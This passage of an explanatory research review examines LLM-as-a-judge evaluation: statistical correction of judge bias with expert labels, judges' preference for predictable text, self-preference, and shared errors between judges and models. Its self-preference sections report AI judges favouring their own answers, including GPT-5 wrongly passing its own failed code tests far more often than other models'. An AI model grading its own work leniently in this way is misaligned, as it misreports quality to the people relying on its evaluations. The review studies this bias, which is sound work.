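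*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) is closer to the case of a weaker judge. It covered 16 models from two successive half-years, and for each half-year it tried the three strongest models from the previous half-year as judges, one at a time. The choice of judge made little difference to the error in its predictions. The scoring method mattered more, and comparing answers in pairs worked better than scoring them individually. However, judges from the same period could share blind spots, so similar results from all three don't show that any of them recognized the newer models' best answers.

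### Correcting the scores with true labels

If experts label some of the answers as correct or wrong, an evaluator can estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. Dorner and colleagues study this correction:

corrected score = average judge score on the unlabelled answers + average of (true score − judge score) on the labelled answers

Suppose the judge scores model B at 85% on a very large set of answers, and experts then label 200 more. The experts mark 188 of them correct (94%), while the judge accepts 171 (85.5%). Adding this 8.5-point difference to the judge's original 85% gives a corrected score of 93.5%, which is much closer to the true 95%.

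But the expert labels alone would have given 94%, which is even closer. The correction removes the judge's bias on average, but it adds noise, because a different 200 answers would have given a different estimate of the bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this noise as the judge's error rate minus the square of its bias, divided by the number of labels. For model B, the numerator is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. For the labels alone, it is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The corrected score therefore has four times the variance of the estimate from the labels alone.

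The remedy is to take a weighted average of the corrected score and the score from the labels alone, giving the corrected score less weight when the judge is less informative. The best weight depends on the correlation, ρ, between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With that weight and a very large number of judged answers, the variance is 1 − ρ² times what the labels alone would give. A judge can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by a fraction ρ², which is a quarter when the correlation is 0.5.

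For models A and B, ρ² is about 0.01, so using the judge saves only around 1% of the labels, even though 80% of its verdicts are right. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one ninth for any model that meets the conditions of the reversal, as long as the judge is right more than half the time.

### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

The main theorem drops those conditions. It assumes only that the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, and no more often than the judged model's answers. Then ρ² is at most one half, so an evaluation that needs 1,000 expert labels without a judge needs at least 500 with one, however many answers the judge grades. Dorner and colleagues also prove that, when experts label a random sample, no other unbiased method can beat the weighted correction. The result also holds for human judges, such as crowdworkers whose majority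 verdict is less accurate than the model.

The limit makes sense because the evaluator wants to count the model's mistakes, and the judge makes at least as many mistakes itself. Suppose the model's answers and the judge's verdicts are both 95% accurate. If all of the judge's errors are false rejections, it rejects ten answers in 100, of which five are wrong and five are correct. The experts still have to find out how many of the rejections are deserved, but all the wrong answers are among those ten, and ρ² is 0.47. If all of the judge's errors are false acceptances, it accepts every answer, and ρ² is zero. So for a corrected score, a judge that wrongly rejects some of a strong model's answers can be far more useful than an equally accurate judge that accepts everything.

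The theorem does not apply to every weaker judge. On two-option questions, a judge that compares answers with its own gives correct verdicts exactly as often as it answers correctly. But on tasks where checking is much easier than solving, a judge's verdicts could be more accurate than the model's answers even though the judge would solve fewer of the problems. The limit then loosens in proportion, so a judge that makes half as many errors as the model could save up to three quarters of the labels.

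In practice the savings were often well below the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 and human experts compared chatbots' answers. The judges saved less than half the labels in every case except when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B on MMLU. The savings were not much better when MMLU was split into its 57 subjects. GPT-4 saved less than half the labels in every subject when it judged Claude, a stronger model, and even Claude saved more than half in only six subjects when it judged GPT-4.

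A judge can also give a confidence score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Dorner and colleagues scored each model's answer by the probability that Llama-3.1 405B gave it. This saved more labels than yes-or-no scores did, but still fewer than half when the judged model was the stronger Claude 3.5. They prove a similar limit for such scores, but only for this method of correction.

Methods that tolerate a little bias fall outside the theorem. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the labelled answers to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then estimates the model's score with the rates kept within those ranges. This makes the estimate less noisy, but biases it if a range is wrong. The mean squared error, which counts both bias and noise, was up to about 9% lower than with other methods, and up to about 30% lower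 when the method estimated error rates separately for answers the judge was more and less confident about. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, but they are too small to remove the need for labels.

Correcting a new model's score with labels from an older model saves labels, but it is risky for the same reason that the ranking reversed, which is that the judge's errors differ between models. If labels on model A's answers show that the judge overrates it by ten points, subtracting ten points from B's score of 85 gives 75, when the true score is 95. Fiedler found this problem on the biology questions, where Mistral Large had put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen. A correction that took the judge's TPR and TNR from Qwen's answers alone put Gemma 33 points behind. The weighted correction, with labels on each model's own answers, put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which is the right order but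 about three times the true gap of 4.8 points.

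## Do judges prefer text they find easy to predict?

A language model acting as a judge can assign a probability to any answer, including one it would never produce. Some grading methods use this probability as the score. Others use the judge's stated verdict, which may favour text the judge finds easy to predict.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The average log-probability of a text is the mean of the logarithms of these probabilities. Perplexity, as Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it, turns this average into a positive number that rises as the text gets harder to predict:

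perplexity = exp(−average log-probability)

Suppose an answer has three tokens and the judge gives each a probability of 0.5. Its perplexity is 2, as if the judge had faced two equally likely options each time. If the last token has a probability of 0.02 instead, the perplexity rises to about 5.8. Perplexity doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so if a correct and a wrong answer differ only in the last token, and the judge gives the correct token 0.02 and the wrong one 0.5, the wrong answer has the lower perplexity.

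One surprising token barely changes the perplexity of a long answer. If 99 tokens have probability 0.5 and one has probability 0.02, the perplexity is 2.07, compared with 2 if all 100 had probability 0.5. The perplexity of a full page of mathematics therefore depends mostly on its wording and partly on its method, and is a poor guide to how predictable the conclusion was to the judge. Very short texts can have high perplexity because the model has little context to predict them from. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that a story consisting of the single word "Silence" had a perplexity of nearly 500. They then put the writing prompt in front of every story before measuring its perplexity.

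Developers also use perplexity to compare models, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes it as a shared measure of progress. These comparisons use the same text for every model, and lower perplexity means a better model. When a single judge scores different answers, lower perplexity means only that that judge can predict the answer more easily.

### Scores and verdicts

A score based on probability necessarily penalizes rare correct answers. A grader that accepts only answers with a perplexity below 4 would accept the wrong three-token answer above and reject the correct one. The score also depends on phrasing. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can give different probabilities to sentences with the same meaning if their word order or structure differs. A scorer that knew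 more would give true answers higher probabilities, but it would still give a low score to a true answer in unusual words.

A judge that gives verdicts can assign an answer low probability and still accept it. For example, a proof can contain a step that few people would think of but anyone in the field can check. However, the same network produces both the probability and the verdict, and it was trained mostly to predict text, so a link between them would not be surprising, though only experiments can show whether one exists.

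### Comparisons with human ratings

Ohi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B score sentences that people had already scored. Some sentences expressed structured facts in English, and the others were corrections of ungrammatical sentences. They subtracted the human score from the judge's score, then calculated the rank correlation between this difference and the sentence's log-probability. A positive correlation means the judge tends to score likely sentences higher, and unlikely ones lower, than people do.

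The overall correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2 on the factual sentences, and 0.43 and 0.21 on the corrections. On the factual sentences, the correlation was higher for data coverage marks (0.40 and 0.24) than for fluency marks (0.26 and 0.20). Data coverage is whether a sentence includes all the facts, which shouldn't depend on its phrasing. So some sentences seem to have lost marks for content because of unusual wording.

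The study gives weaker evidence that the wording had to be unfamiliar to the judge itself. GPT-3.5's probabilities were not available, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2's for both judges, and GPT-3.5 still showed the stronger correlation. They also used whole-sentence log-probability, which falls as sentences get longer, so a judge that underrated long sentences would have produced a similar pattern. Showing the judges eight highly biased cases with their human scores cut the correlation on the factual sentences from 0.17 to 0.02 for Llama 2, but only from 0.38 to 0.32 for GPT-3.5.

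In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) made the broader claim that judges prefer text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it, and later studies have tried to test this. The 2024 paper used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where a person asks a question, sees answers from two models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Eight models from the collection (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six open models, including Vicuna-13B) then judged these pairs, seeing the two answers in both orders.

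For the six open models, whose probabilities are available, the researchers grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. In each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer. Four of the six judges, and all the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models tested afterwards, favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most judges, the pattern was similar whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges' preference for their own model family shrank by 61% after an adjustment for how predictable the judge found each answer, though this doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference.

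These results can't show that judges reject correct answers, because the human vote is the only standard of quality in the data. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items, and neither GPT-4's answer nor GPT-3.5's was wrong. GPT-4 preferred its own, which began by explaining that it could not see the user's surroundings, while people preferred GPT-3.5's plain list.

Comparing judges with human voters could also make an accurate judge look biased. Suppose the more predictable answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs. A perfect judge would choose the more predictable answer 70 times. Voters who pick the better answer 75% of the time would choose the more predictable one only 60 times, so the perfect judge would seem to favour predictable text. This could explain part of the result for Llama 3, but it probably doesn't explain the result for a small early model like Vicuna-7B, which is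 unlikely to be more accurate than the voters.

Wataoka and colleagues suggest that high-perplexity text may cover subjects the judge does not fully understand. If so, a weaker judge should penalize a stronger model's answers more, since it understands fewer subjects. But they didn't test this, and in the individual cases of bias they examined, the two answers often differed in style and contained no clear factual errors.

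### Does training make judges favour predictable text?

Most judges have gone through post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. Post-training also makes a model's writing more predictable, and Nik Khah and Bahreini cite research that attributes this partly to human raters' preference for familiar text. If post-training also made judges score predictable writing higher, a model that learned to write more originally might see no improvement in its scores, or even a drop.

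Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. In both families, a base model is trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (direct preference optimization, or DPO). OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model from each stage wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The two stories in each pair came from different stages.

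Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers ended their prompt just before the letter naming the better story and recorded the probabilities the judge gave to "A" and "B". They averaged these over both orders of the stories, then estimated how much a judge's probability of choosing a story rose with the story's predictability, holding length constant.

| Stage | Surprise per token in its stories | As a judge, lean towards the more predictable story | Chose intact over scrambled story when asked which was "better" | The same, when asked which was "more creative" |
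|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | baseline | 2.3 points | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −9.2% | 1.9 points | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −7.0% | 2.6 points | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | 2.8 points | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | baseline | −0.8 points | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | −24.9% | −0.8 points | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | −24.0% | −2.5 points | 98% | 40% |

Surprise is the average log-probability under the other family's base model, with the minus sign removed. The lean is for a pair of stories that differ in predictability by an average amount. A negative lean means that the judge favoured the less predictable story.

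Training changed the writing a good deal but hardly changed the judging. The perplexity of Zephyr's stories, for instance, fell from about 8.2 to 4.9 after SFT, but no judge's preference for predictable stories grew by as much as one point. These estimates are uncertain because there were only ten prompts. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore also calculated a plausible upper bound on the growth, which was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

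This finding is about how the preference for predictable text changed during training, so it doesn't contradict Wataoka and colleagues, who measured how strong that preference is in finished models. OLMo-2's base model already slightly favoured predictable stories, and the data can't rule out that training doubled this preference.

Which way the judges lean is also uncertain. More predictable stories mostly came from later stages of training, so a judge that preferred later stories for their quality would appear to prefer predictable ones. When the researchers controlled for training stage, the lean of the trained OLMo-2 judges almost disappeared.

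A judge might show no preference for predictable text because it can't tell good stories from bad ones. To check for this, the researchers paired intact stories with copies that had the same words in random order. A judge passed if it chose the intact story at least 80% of the time. All seven judges passed when asked which story was "better", but only the two base models passed when asked which was "more creative". On that second question, most of the trained judges tended to answer "A" whichever story came first.

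Zephyr's SFT judge instead chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. This is the opposite of a penalty for unfamiliar text, since a judge could hardly predict words in random order. Nik Khah and Bahreini think this judge took "creative" to mean "unusual".

The same judges chose the right story only 50–70% of the time on an easy test, in which one story answered the prompt and the other answered a different prompt. Guessing would give 50%. These judges may therefore be a poor guide to how a capable judge treats correct answers. Short stories also have no correct answers, and none of the writers was much stronger than its judge. Larger models, or judges that reason before giving a verdict, could behave differently.

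The researchers then tried to produce pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability. Asking Zephyr for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, did make them less predictable, but it also made them worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini rated four pairs without knowing which story was which. For coherence, they gave all four ordinary stories 5 out of 5 and the high-temperature stories 2, 3, 4 and 4. In one of the weaker stories, a map shows a river, but the next line states that the river has not existed for centuries.

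They also tried pairing ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, but of the four less predictable stories they rated, two scored only 1 and 2. With no clean pairs to show the judges, they stopped there. A fair test needs unusual answers that are known to be good.

### Tests with known correct answers

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Fairness or Fluency?*, using multiple-choice questions that professional translators had translated into 14 languages. The judge chose between the correct option and one wrong option, which were sometimes in different languages. A correct answer in Yoruba has the same meaning as the English original, but uses words that most judges would rarely produce. The design therefore varies the wording without changing whether the answer is correct.

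Although instructed to ignore the language of the answers, most judges were more accurate on English questions when the correct answer was in English and the wrong one in another language than when the languages were swapped. So they rejected some correct answers that they would have accepted in English. This is the clearest evidence among these studies that unfamiliar wording can lead a judge to reject a correct answer, although the study doesn't test whether weaker judges are more biased.

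Familiarity may not be the whole explanation, because the question's language also affected the judgments. When the question was not in English, Aya Expanse 32B still favoured English answers almost every time, but M-Prometheus-14B almost always favoured answers in the question's language. M-Prometheus may simply be checking that an answer is in the same language as its question.

The researchers then tested whether low perplexity explains the preference for English. To measure the perplexity of an answer's content without the effect of a style the judge would not use, they had the judge answer the question in its own way, used GPT-4.1 to insert each option into that answer, and measured perplexity only over the inserted part. In tests of M-Prometheus with English and Chinese answers, the correlation between the difference in log perplexity and the judge's preference was about −0.3 to −0.4.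 The judge tended to prefer the answer with lower perplexity, but perplexity accounted for only about 9–16% of the variation in its preferences.

Even this modest correlation could arise without the judge favouring predictable text. A judge that reaches the wrong answer itself will give the correct one a low probability and also vote against it, which would make perplexity and preference correlate. The judge would be rejecting an unfamiliar conclusion, much as GPT-4o rejected the correct answer to the probability puzzle after getting a different one.

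Differences in perplexity accounted for only part of the language bias. For the same difference in perplexity between two answers, M-Prometheus favoured an English answer more when the other was in Chinese than when it was also in English. When Zhou, Luo and colleagues added language to a regression that predicted the judge's preference from perplexity, the prediction improved most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. They warn that their measure of perplexity still picks up some differences in phrasing, which may make language look more important than it is. If the result holds, a study that measures unfamiliarity only by perplexity will miss part of the penalty.

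Images allow a different test, where the typical option is always wrong. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) introduces 45,400 pairs of generated images to test judges that score how well an image matches a written prompt. One prompt describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but the branch is wrong. Other pairs contrast unusual and typical objects, or people who do and don't fit a social stereotype.

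The table shows how often each judge scored the correct image higher in a sample of 900 pairs that people also judged.

| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human judges | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 27% | 38% | 32% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |

CLIPScore is an automatic measure of how closely an image and a text match. A measure that couldn't detect the wrong detail but was otherwise unbiased would pick the correct image about half the time. CLIPScore did so much less often, so it must usually have scored the typical image higher. Poor image quality doesn't seem to be the reason, because two general quality measures gave the correct and wrong images almost equal scores. Like a score based on a text's probability, CLIPScore can reward an answer for being typical even when the prompt rules it out.

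The results for GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-4B, two language models that can read images, are harder to interpret. Both had instructions to consider only whether the image was correct. GPT-5 did better than the much smaller Qwen model, as expected if weaker judges penalize unusual answers more. But GPT-5 scored close to 50%, so it may have missed many of the wrong details. Roy and colleagues also count a tie as a failure, so a judge that often gave both images the same mark would get a low score even if it had no preference for typical images.

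Roy and colleagues trained a version of the Qwen model on separate pairs of the same kind, and its accuracy rose to 91–98%, higher than the human majority's. But the unusual image is correct in every pair, so a judge could get a perfect score by always choosing it. If the trained judge partly learned this shortcut, it would accept wrong images elsewhere because they look unusual. A better test would also include pairs where the typical image is correct.

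## Is self-preference a penalty on other models' correct answers?

A judge's own answers are the most familiar to it, so if judges penalize unfamiliar answers, they should favour their own over equally good ones by other models. In a direct comparison, this preference can lead a judge to choose its own wrong answer over another model's correct one.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models favour their own text because they recognize it. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarize news articles, then showed each model pairs of summaries, one of which was its own. They asked each model which summary was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. It also preferred its own summaries more strongly than people did. People chose them over GPT-3.5's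 in 57% of comparisons and over Llama 2's in 63%.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. After 500 examples, both did so more than 90% of the time, and the better a model was at this, the more strongly it preferred its own summaries. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing lengths or counting vowels, followed the same trend. This suggests that recognition contributes to self-preference, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation can't prove it. For example, a model that has learned to pick its own summary out of a pair might keep picking it when asked which summary is better.

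Summaries also have no single correct version, so the study can't show that a judge rejected a correct answer. Testing for that requires questions with known answers.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks were mathematics problems from MATH-500, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and short programming tasks. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. They use "self-preference" for any choice of the judge's own answer, and call it legitimate if that answer is correct and the other is wrong, and harmful if the reverse is true.

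Strong models mostly chose their own answers because those answers were right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on MATH-500 pairs with exactly one correct answer, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time on MATH-500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. More accurate models tended to have higher rates of this harmful self-preference, though the trend was weaker on programming.

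Both findings can hold because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs with exactly one correct answer each, and its own answer is correct in 90 of them. It chooses its own answer in 89 of these 90 pairs and in eight of the other ten. Then 89 of its 97 choices of its own answer (92%) are legitimate, yet it rejects eight of the other model's ten correct answers.

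Now suppose the same judge compares its answers with a stronger model's, and its own answer is correct in only ten of the 100 pairs. If it behaves as before, it chooses its own answer in nearly all of those ten pairs, but also over 72 of the stronger model's 90 correct answers. Only 12% of these choices are legitimate. The reassuring figure for Qwen2.5-72B therefore depends on comparing it mostly with weaker models.

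The experiment doesn't show that weaker judges would do this much damage, because weaker judges had lower rates of harmful self-preference. The hypothesis that weaker judges penalize unfamiliar answers more predicts the opposite. But weaker judges get more questions wrong, so they have more chances to reject a correct answer in favour of their own.

### Would any wrong answer have won?

A judge that couldn't solve a question may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right. It would then choose its own wrong answer about half the time, even if it had no preference for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this confounds most measurements of self-preference, including Chen and colleagues'. Harmful self-preference can occur only on questions the judge got wrong, where its verdicts are least reliable.

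For their control, Roytburg and colleagues took questions that the judge answered wrongly and a second model answered correctly. They recorded the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the correct one, then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer and recorded the probability that the judge votes for that. The second probability measures how often the judge chooses a wrong answer that isn't its own, and the difference between the two is the self-preference that remains. For tasks without a correct answer, they used answers that other judges had rated as worse.

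They repeated four earlier studies with this control, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, using 37,448 evaluation pairs in total. Only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant. On average, the control explained 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. The introduction and conclusion both present the 89.6% this way, and the individual results fit that reading, although the abstract appears to attach the figure to the results that stayed significant.

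Some of those results are below. The third column is the difference between the other two figures that Roytburg and colleagues report.

| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own wrong or worse answer | Same, for another model's wrong or worse answer | Remaining self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 54% | 34% | +20 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 33% | 38% | −5 points |
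| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65% | 42% | +23 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 54% | 51% | +3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47% | 70% | −23 points |

Qwen2.5-3B performed close to chance regardless of which model had written the wrong answer. GPT-4 was more likely to choose the worse summary when another model had written it than when GPT-4 had, which casts doubt on the earlier finding about summaries. This result depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were worse. The figure for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH-500 is lower than Chen and colleagues' 86%, at least partly because it averages the probability of a vote instead of counting final verdicts.

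The reduction averaged 89.6% but varied widely between judges. A judge that preferred other models' wrong answers counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets judges with a real preference for their own. Qwen2.5-72B kept more than a third of its measured self-preference on MATH-500, but it had answered only 20 of those problems wrongly. Larger models still generally showed more self-preference than smaller ones.

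Much apparent self-preference is therefore an inability to tell which answer is right, but the model with the correct answer still loses votes. When Qwen2.5-72B judged MATH-500 problems it had failed, the correct answer lost 54% of the votes to Qwen's own wrong answer. It would still have lost about 34% if the wrong answer had come from another model. Barring Qwen from grading its own answers would therefore recover only the other 20 points.

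The control may also remove part of the penalty on unfamiliar conclusions. If the third model made the same mistake as the judge, a judge that rejected the correct answer for disagreeing with its own solution would do so in both comparisons, and the subtraction would cancel the effect. Roytburg and colleagues found similar but noisier results when they used only third models with the same wrong answer as the judge. Because the judge's and the third model's answers then reach the same conclusion, any remaining self-preference must come from something else, such as the wording or the method.

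Having judges reason before the verdict doesn't clearly solve self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but results with the new control were mixed, and Qwen models seemed to favour their own answers more.

### Self-preference when the judge sees one answer at a time

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for self-preference when judges grade each answer on its own instead of choosing between answers. The judges decided whether an answer met one item on a checklist, and a program determined the correct verdict. Some items were instructions, such as using no commas. Others were 5,685 tests for solutions to 177 coding problems. Twelve models wrote answers and judged one another's.

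The researchers compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own failed items and those of unrelated models. Eight of the twelve judges were significantly more lenient on their own programs. GPT-5 was the most extreme, passing 38% of its own failed tests but only about 2% of those by unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 30% of its own and 17% of the others'. On the simple instructions, the difference was significant for only two judges.

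GPT-5's mistakes may be harder to detect than other models'. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only the tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still five to twelve times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as the other model's. Its mistakes may still be harder to detect on these tests, since two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

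These errors are all false acceptances, so they don't directly measure how GPT-5 treats other models' correct answers. It can't have rejected many correct answers, though. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, and most of the programs passed most of their tests, so it wrongly marked as failed only about 3% of the tests that programs had passed.

A judge that inflates its own score can still put other models at a relative disadvantage. GPT-5 failed 6% of the tests, so wrongly passing 38% of those failures as a judge raises its own score by about two points. A rival that failed 15% of the tests would gain about 0.3 points if GPT-5 treated it like the average unrelated model. On medical conversations, where a majority of five judges served as the reference, GPT-5 raised its own score by four to five points relative to other models' scores. Two Llama judges, however, wrongly passed their own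 failed items less often than other models'.

Pombal and colleagues also tested three possible causes of self-preference. Self-preference increased with the length of the judge's own answer on programming and medical conversations, perhaps because long answers are harder to check. Perplexity explained less, although Wataoka and colleagues had proposed that judges favour predictable text whoever wrote it. Even among the quarter of programs that a judge found easiest to predict, the judge was 1.48 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed if the program was its own. This control is coarse, because a judge's own programs may be the most predictable ones within that quarter. It also covers only the nine open models, not GPT-5.

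Recognition made the clearest difference. Those nine judges were 1.88 times as likely to mark failed tests as passed for programs they correctly identified as their own as for programs by unrelated models, but only 0.72 times as likely when they failed to identify their own. This fits Panickssery and colleagues' account, but a judge could also both identify a program as its own and pass its failed tests because the program looks right to it.

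### Model families and authorship labels

The preference for familiar answers extends to related models. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers to 194 open-ended prompts, and no judge saw its own answers. Qwen judges chose their own family's answers 16 points more often than they chose other families' answers, while Yi judges showed no such preference. These figures don't isolate family preference, since every judge tended to favour Qwen's answers, probably because they were better.

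Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers the same and changed the judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% of its support, compared with 54% from the other judges, and the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 50%, compared with 42% from the others. All four families showed a preference for their own answers, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points. The preference didn't shrink when the researchers controlled for human ratings of the same answers. It may be an underestimate, because judges reversed their choice in 55% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and the researchers counted those pairs as ties. However, the prompts have no known correct answers, so a judge's extra support for its own family may not come at the expense of a better answer.

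Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing by having ten models choose story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, each about an event, character, setting or style. Each model made 30 selections of 20 sentences. A simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

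Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. Once Chae and colleagues controlled for selection quality and each judge's harshness, the average preference disappeared among the eight judges that distinguished adequately between selections. Individual judges still varied widely, so some may favour their own selections while others mark them down.

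This is some evidence against a general penalty for unfamiliar content, since each judge saw many selections it would rarely have made itself. But a story has no correct set of elements, so a judge might penalize an unusual story idea less than an unusual answer to a mathematics problem.

The researchers then labelled selections, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The same selection scored 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second, so the label must have caused the difference. The true author made no significant difference. Eight of the ten judges gave selections lower scores with the "another language model" label than with no label. GPT-5.5, for example, scored them 0.34 points lower, but didn't raise its scores for selections labelled as its own.

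In a follow-up with research proposals, labeling a proposal as the judge's own work raised its overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12, so the label doesn't always make a judge more generous.

Most judges don't see who wrote an answer, but they can still favour their own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that hiding names in a test on medical questions removed only about 8% of the bias. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer. Chae and colleagues found no average preference without labels, possibly because their story selections contained only ready-made sentences, while the medical answers contained each model's own wording and reasoning. If so, self-preference without labels depends mainly on how an answer is written or argued. The outside judges could also be wrong, so a judge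 that ranks its own answer higher than they do may sometimes be right.

### Does a stronger model lose by making different mistakes?

A judge can favour another model just because the two make the same mistakes, and this alone can make it appear biased towards its own family. Kim and colleagues scored models by whether their answers matched the judge's, so style and recognition could not affect the scores. Some judges still gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company.

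Goel and colleagues developed a measure of this overlap called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so CAPA measures how far their agreement exceeds what their accuracy would produce by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on ten, and they pick the same wrong option on five of those ten, so they agree on 75 questions. Two models with the same accuracy but independent mistakes would agree on about 65.3. CAPA is therefore (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also reflects the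 models' confidence.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to measure how similar nine judges were to 39 models on multiple-choice questions. The judges then scored the models' free-text answers to the same questions without reference answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy.

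A stronger model can lose in two ways when its mistakes differ from the judge's. Suppose a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own. The judge is right on 70 of 100 questions, and two stronger models are each right on 85.

| | Model with similar mistakes | Model with different mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where the judge is right (accepted) | 70 | 60 |
| Correct where the judge is wrong (rejected) | 15 | 25 |
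| Wrong in the same way as the judge (accepted) | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong in some other way (rejected) | 5 | 14 |
| True score | 85 | 85 |
| Judged score | 80 | 61 |

The second model is as accurate as the first but scores 19 points lower. Ten of these points come from the judge wrongly rejecting more of its answers, because the second model is right more often where the judge is wrong. The other nine come from the judge wrongly accepting fewer of its answers. The gap could be smaller for a judge that reads the arguments.

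The experiment with free-text answers measured only the share of answers that a judge accepts, so it can't show how much of the disadvantage comes from judges rejecting correct answers. Its results suggest that similarity affects weaker judges' scores more. A regression predicted a model's score from its similarity to the judge and its accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the coefficients were 1.15 for similarity and 0.53 for accuracy. With the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, they were 0.47 for similarity and 1.04 for accuracy.

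If those coefficients are in the original units, a model that is 10 points more accurate than another but 0.05 less similar to the judge on CAPA would get about the same score from the Llama judge and a score about eight points higher from the Qwen judge. So a weaker judge could give a stronger model little or no credit for being more accurate if the model is also less similar to the judge. Goel and colleagues caution that they have shown only a correlation. To show causation, they would need to make a model less similar to the judge without changing its ability, which is hard to do.

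Whether strong models differ from their judges in this way depends on the judge. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models' mistakes as judges. On one benchmark, the correlation in errors was 0.42 between leading judges from different companies, but 0.07 between a leading judge and an open-weight one. If the same pattern holds for the answers models write, a leading model would share many mistakes with a leading judge but few with a weaker one. The leading judge would then wrongly accept more of the model's answers, and the weaker judge would have more correct answers to reject.

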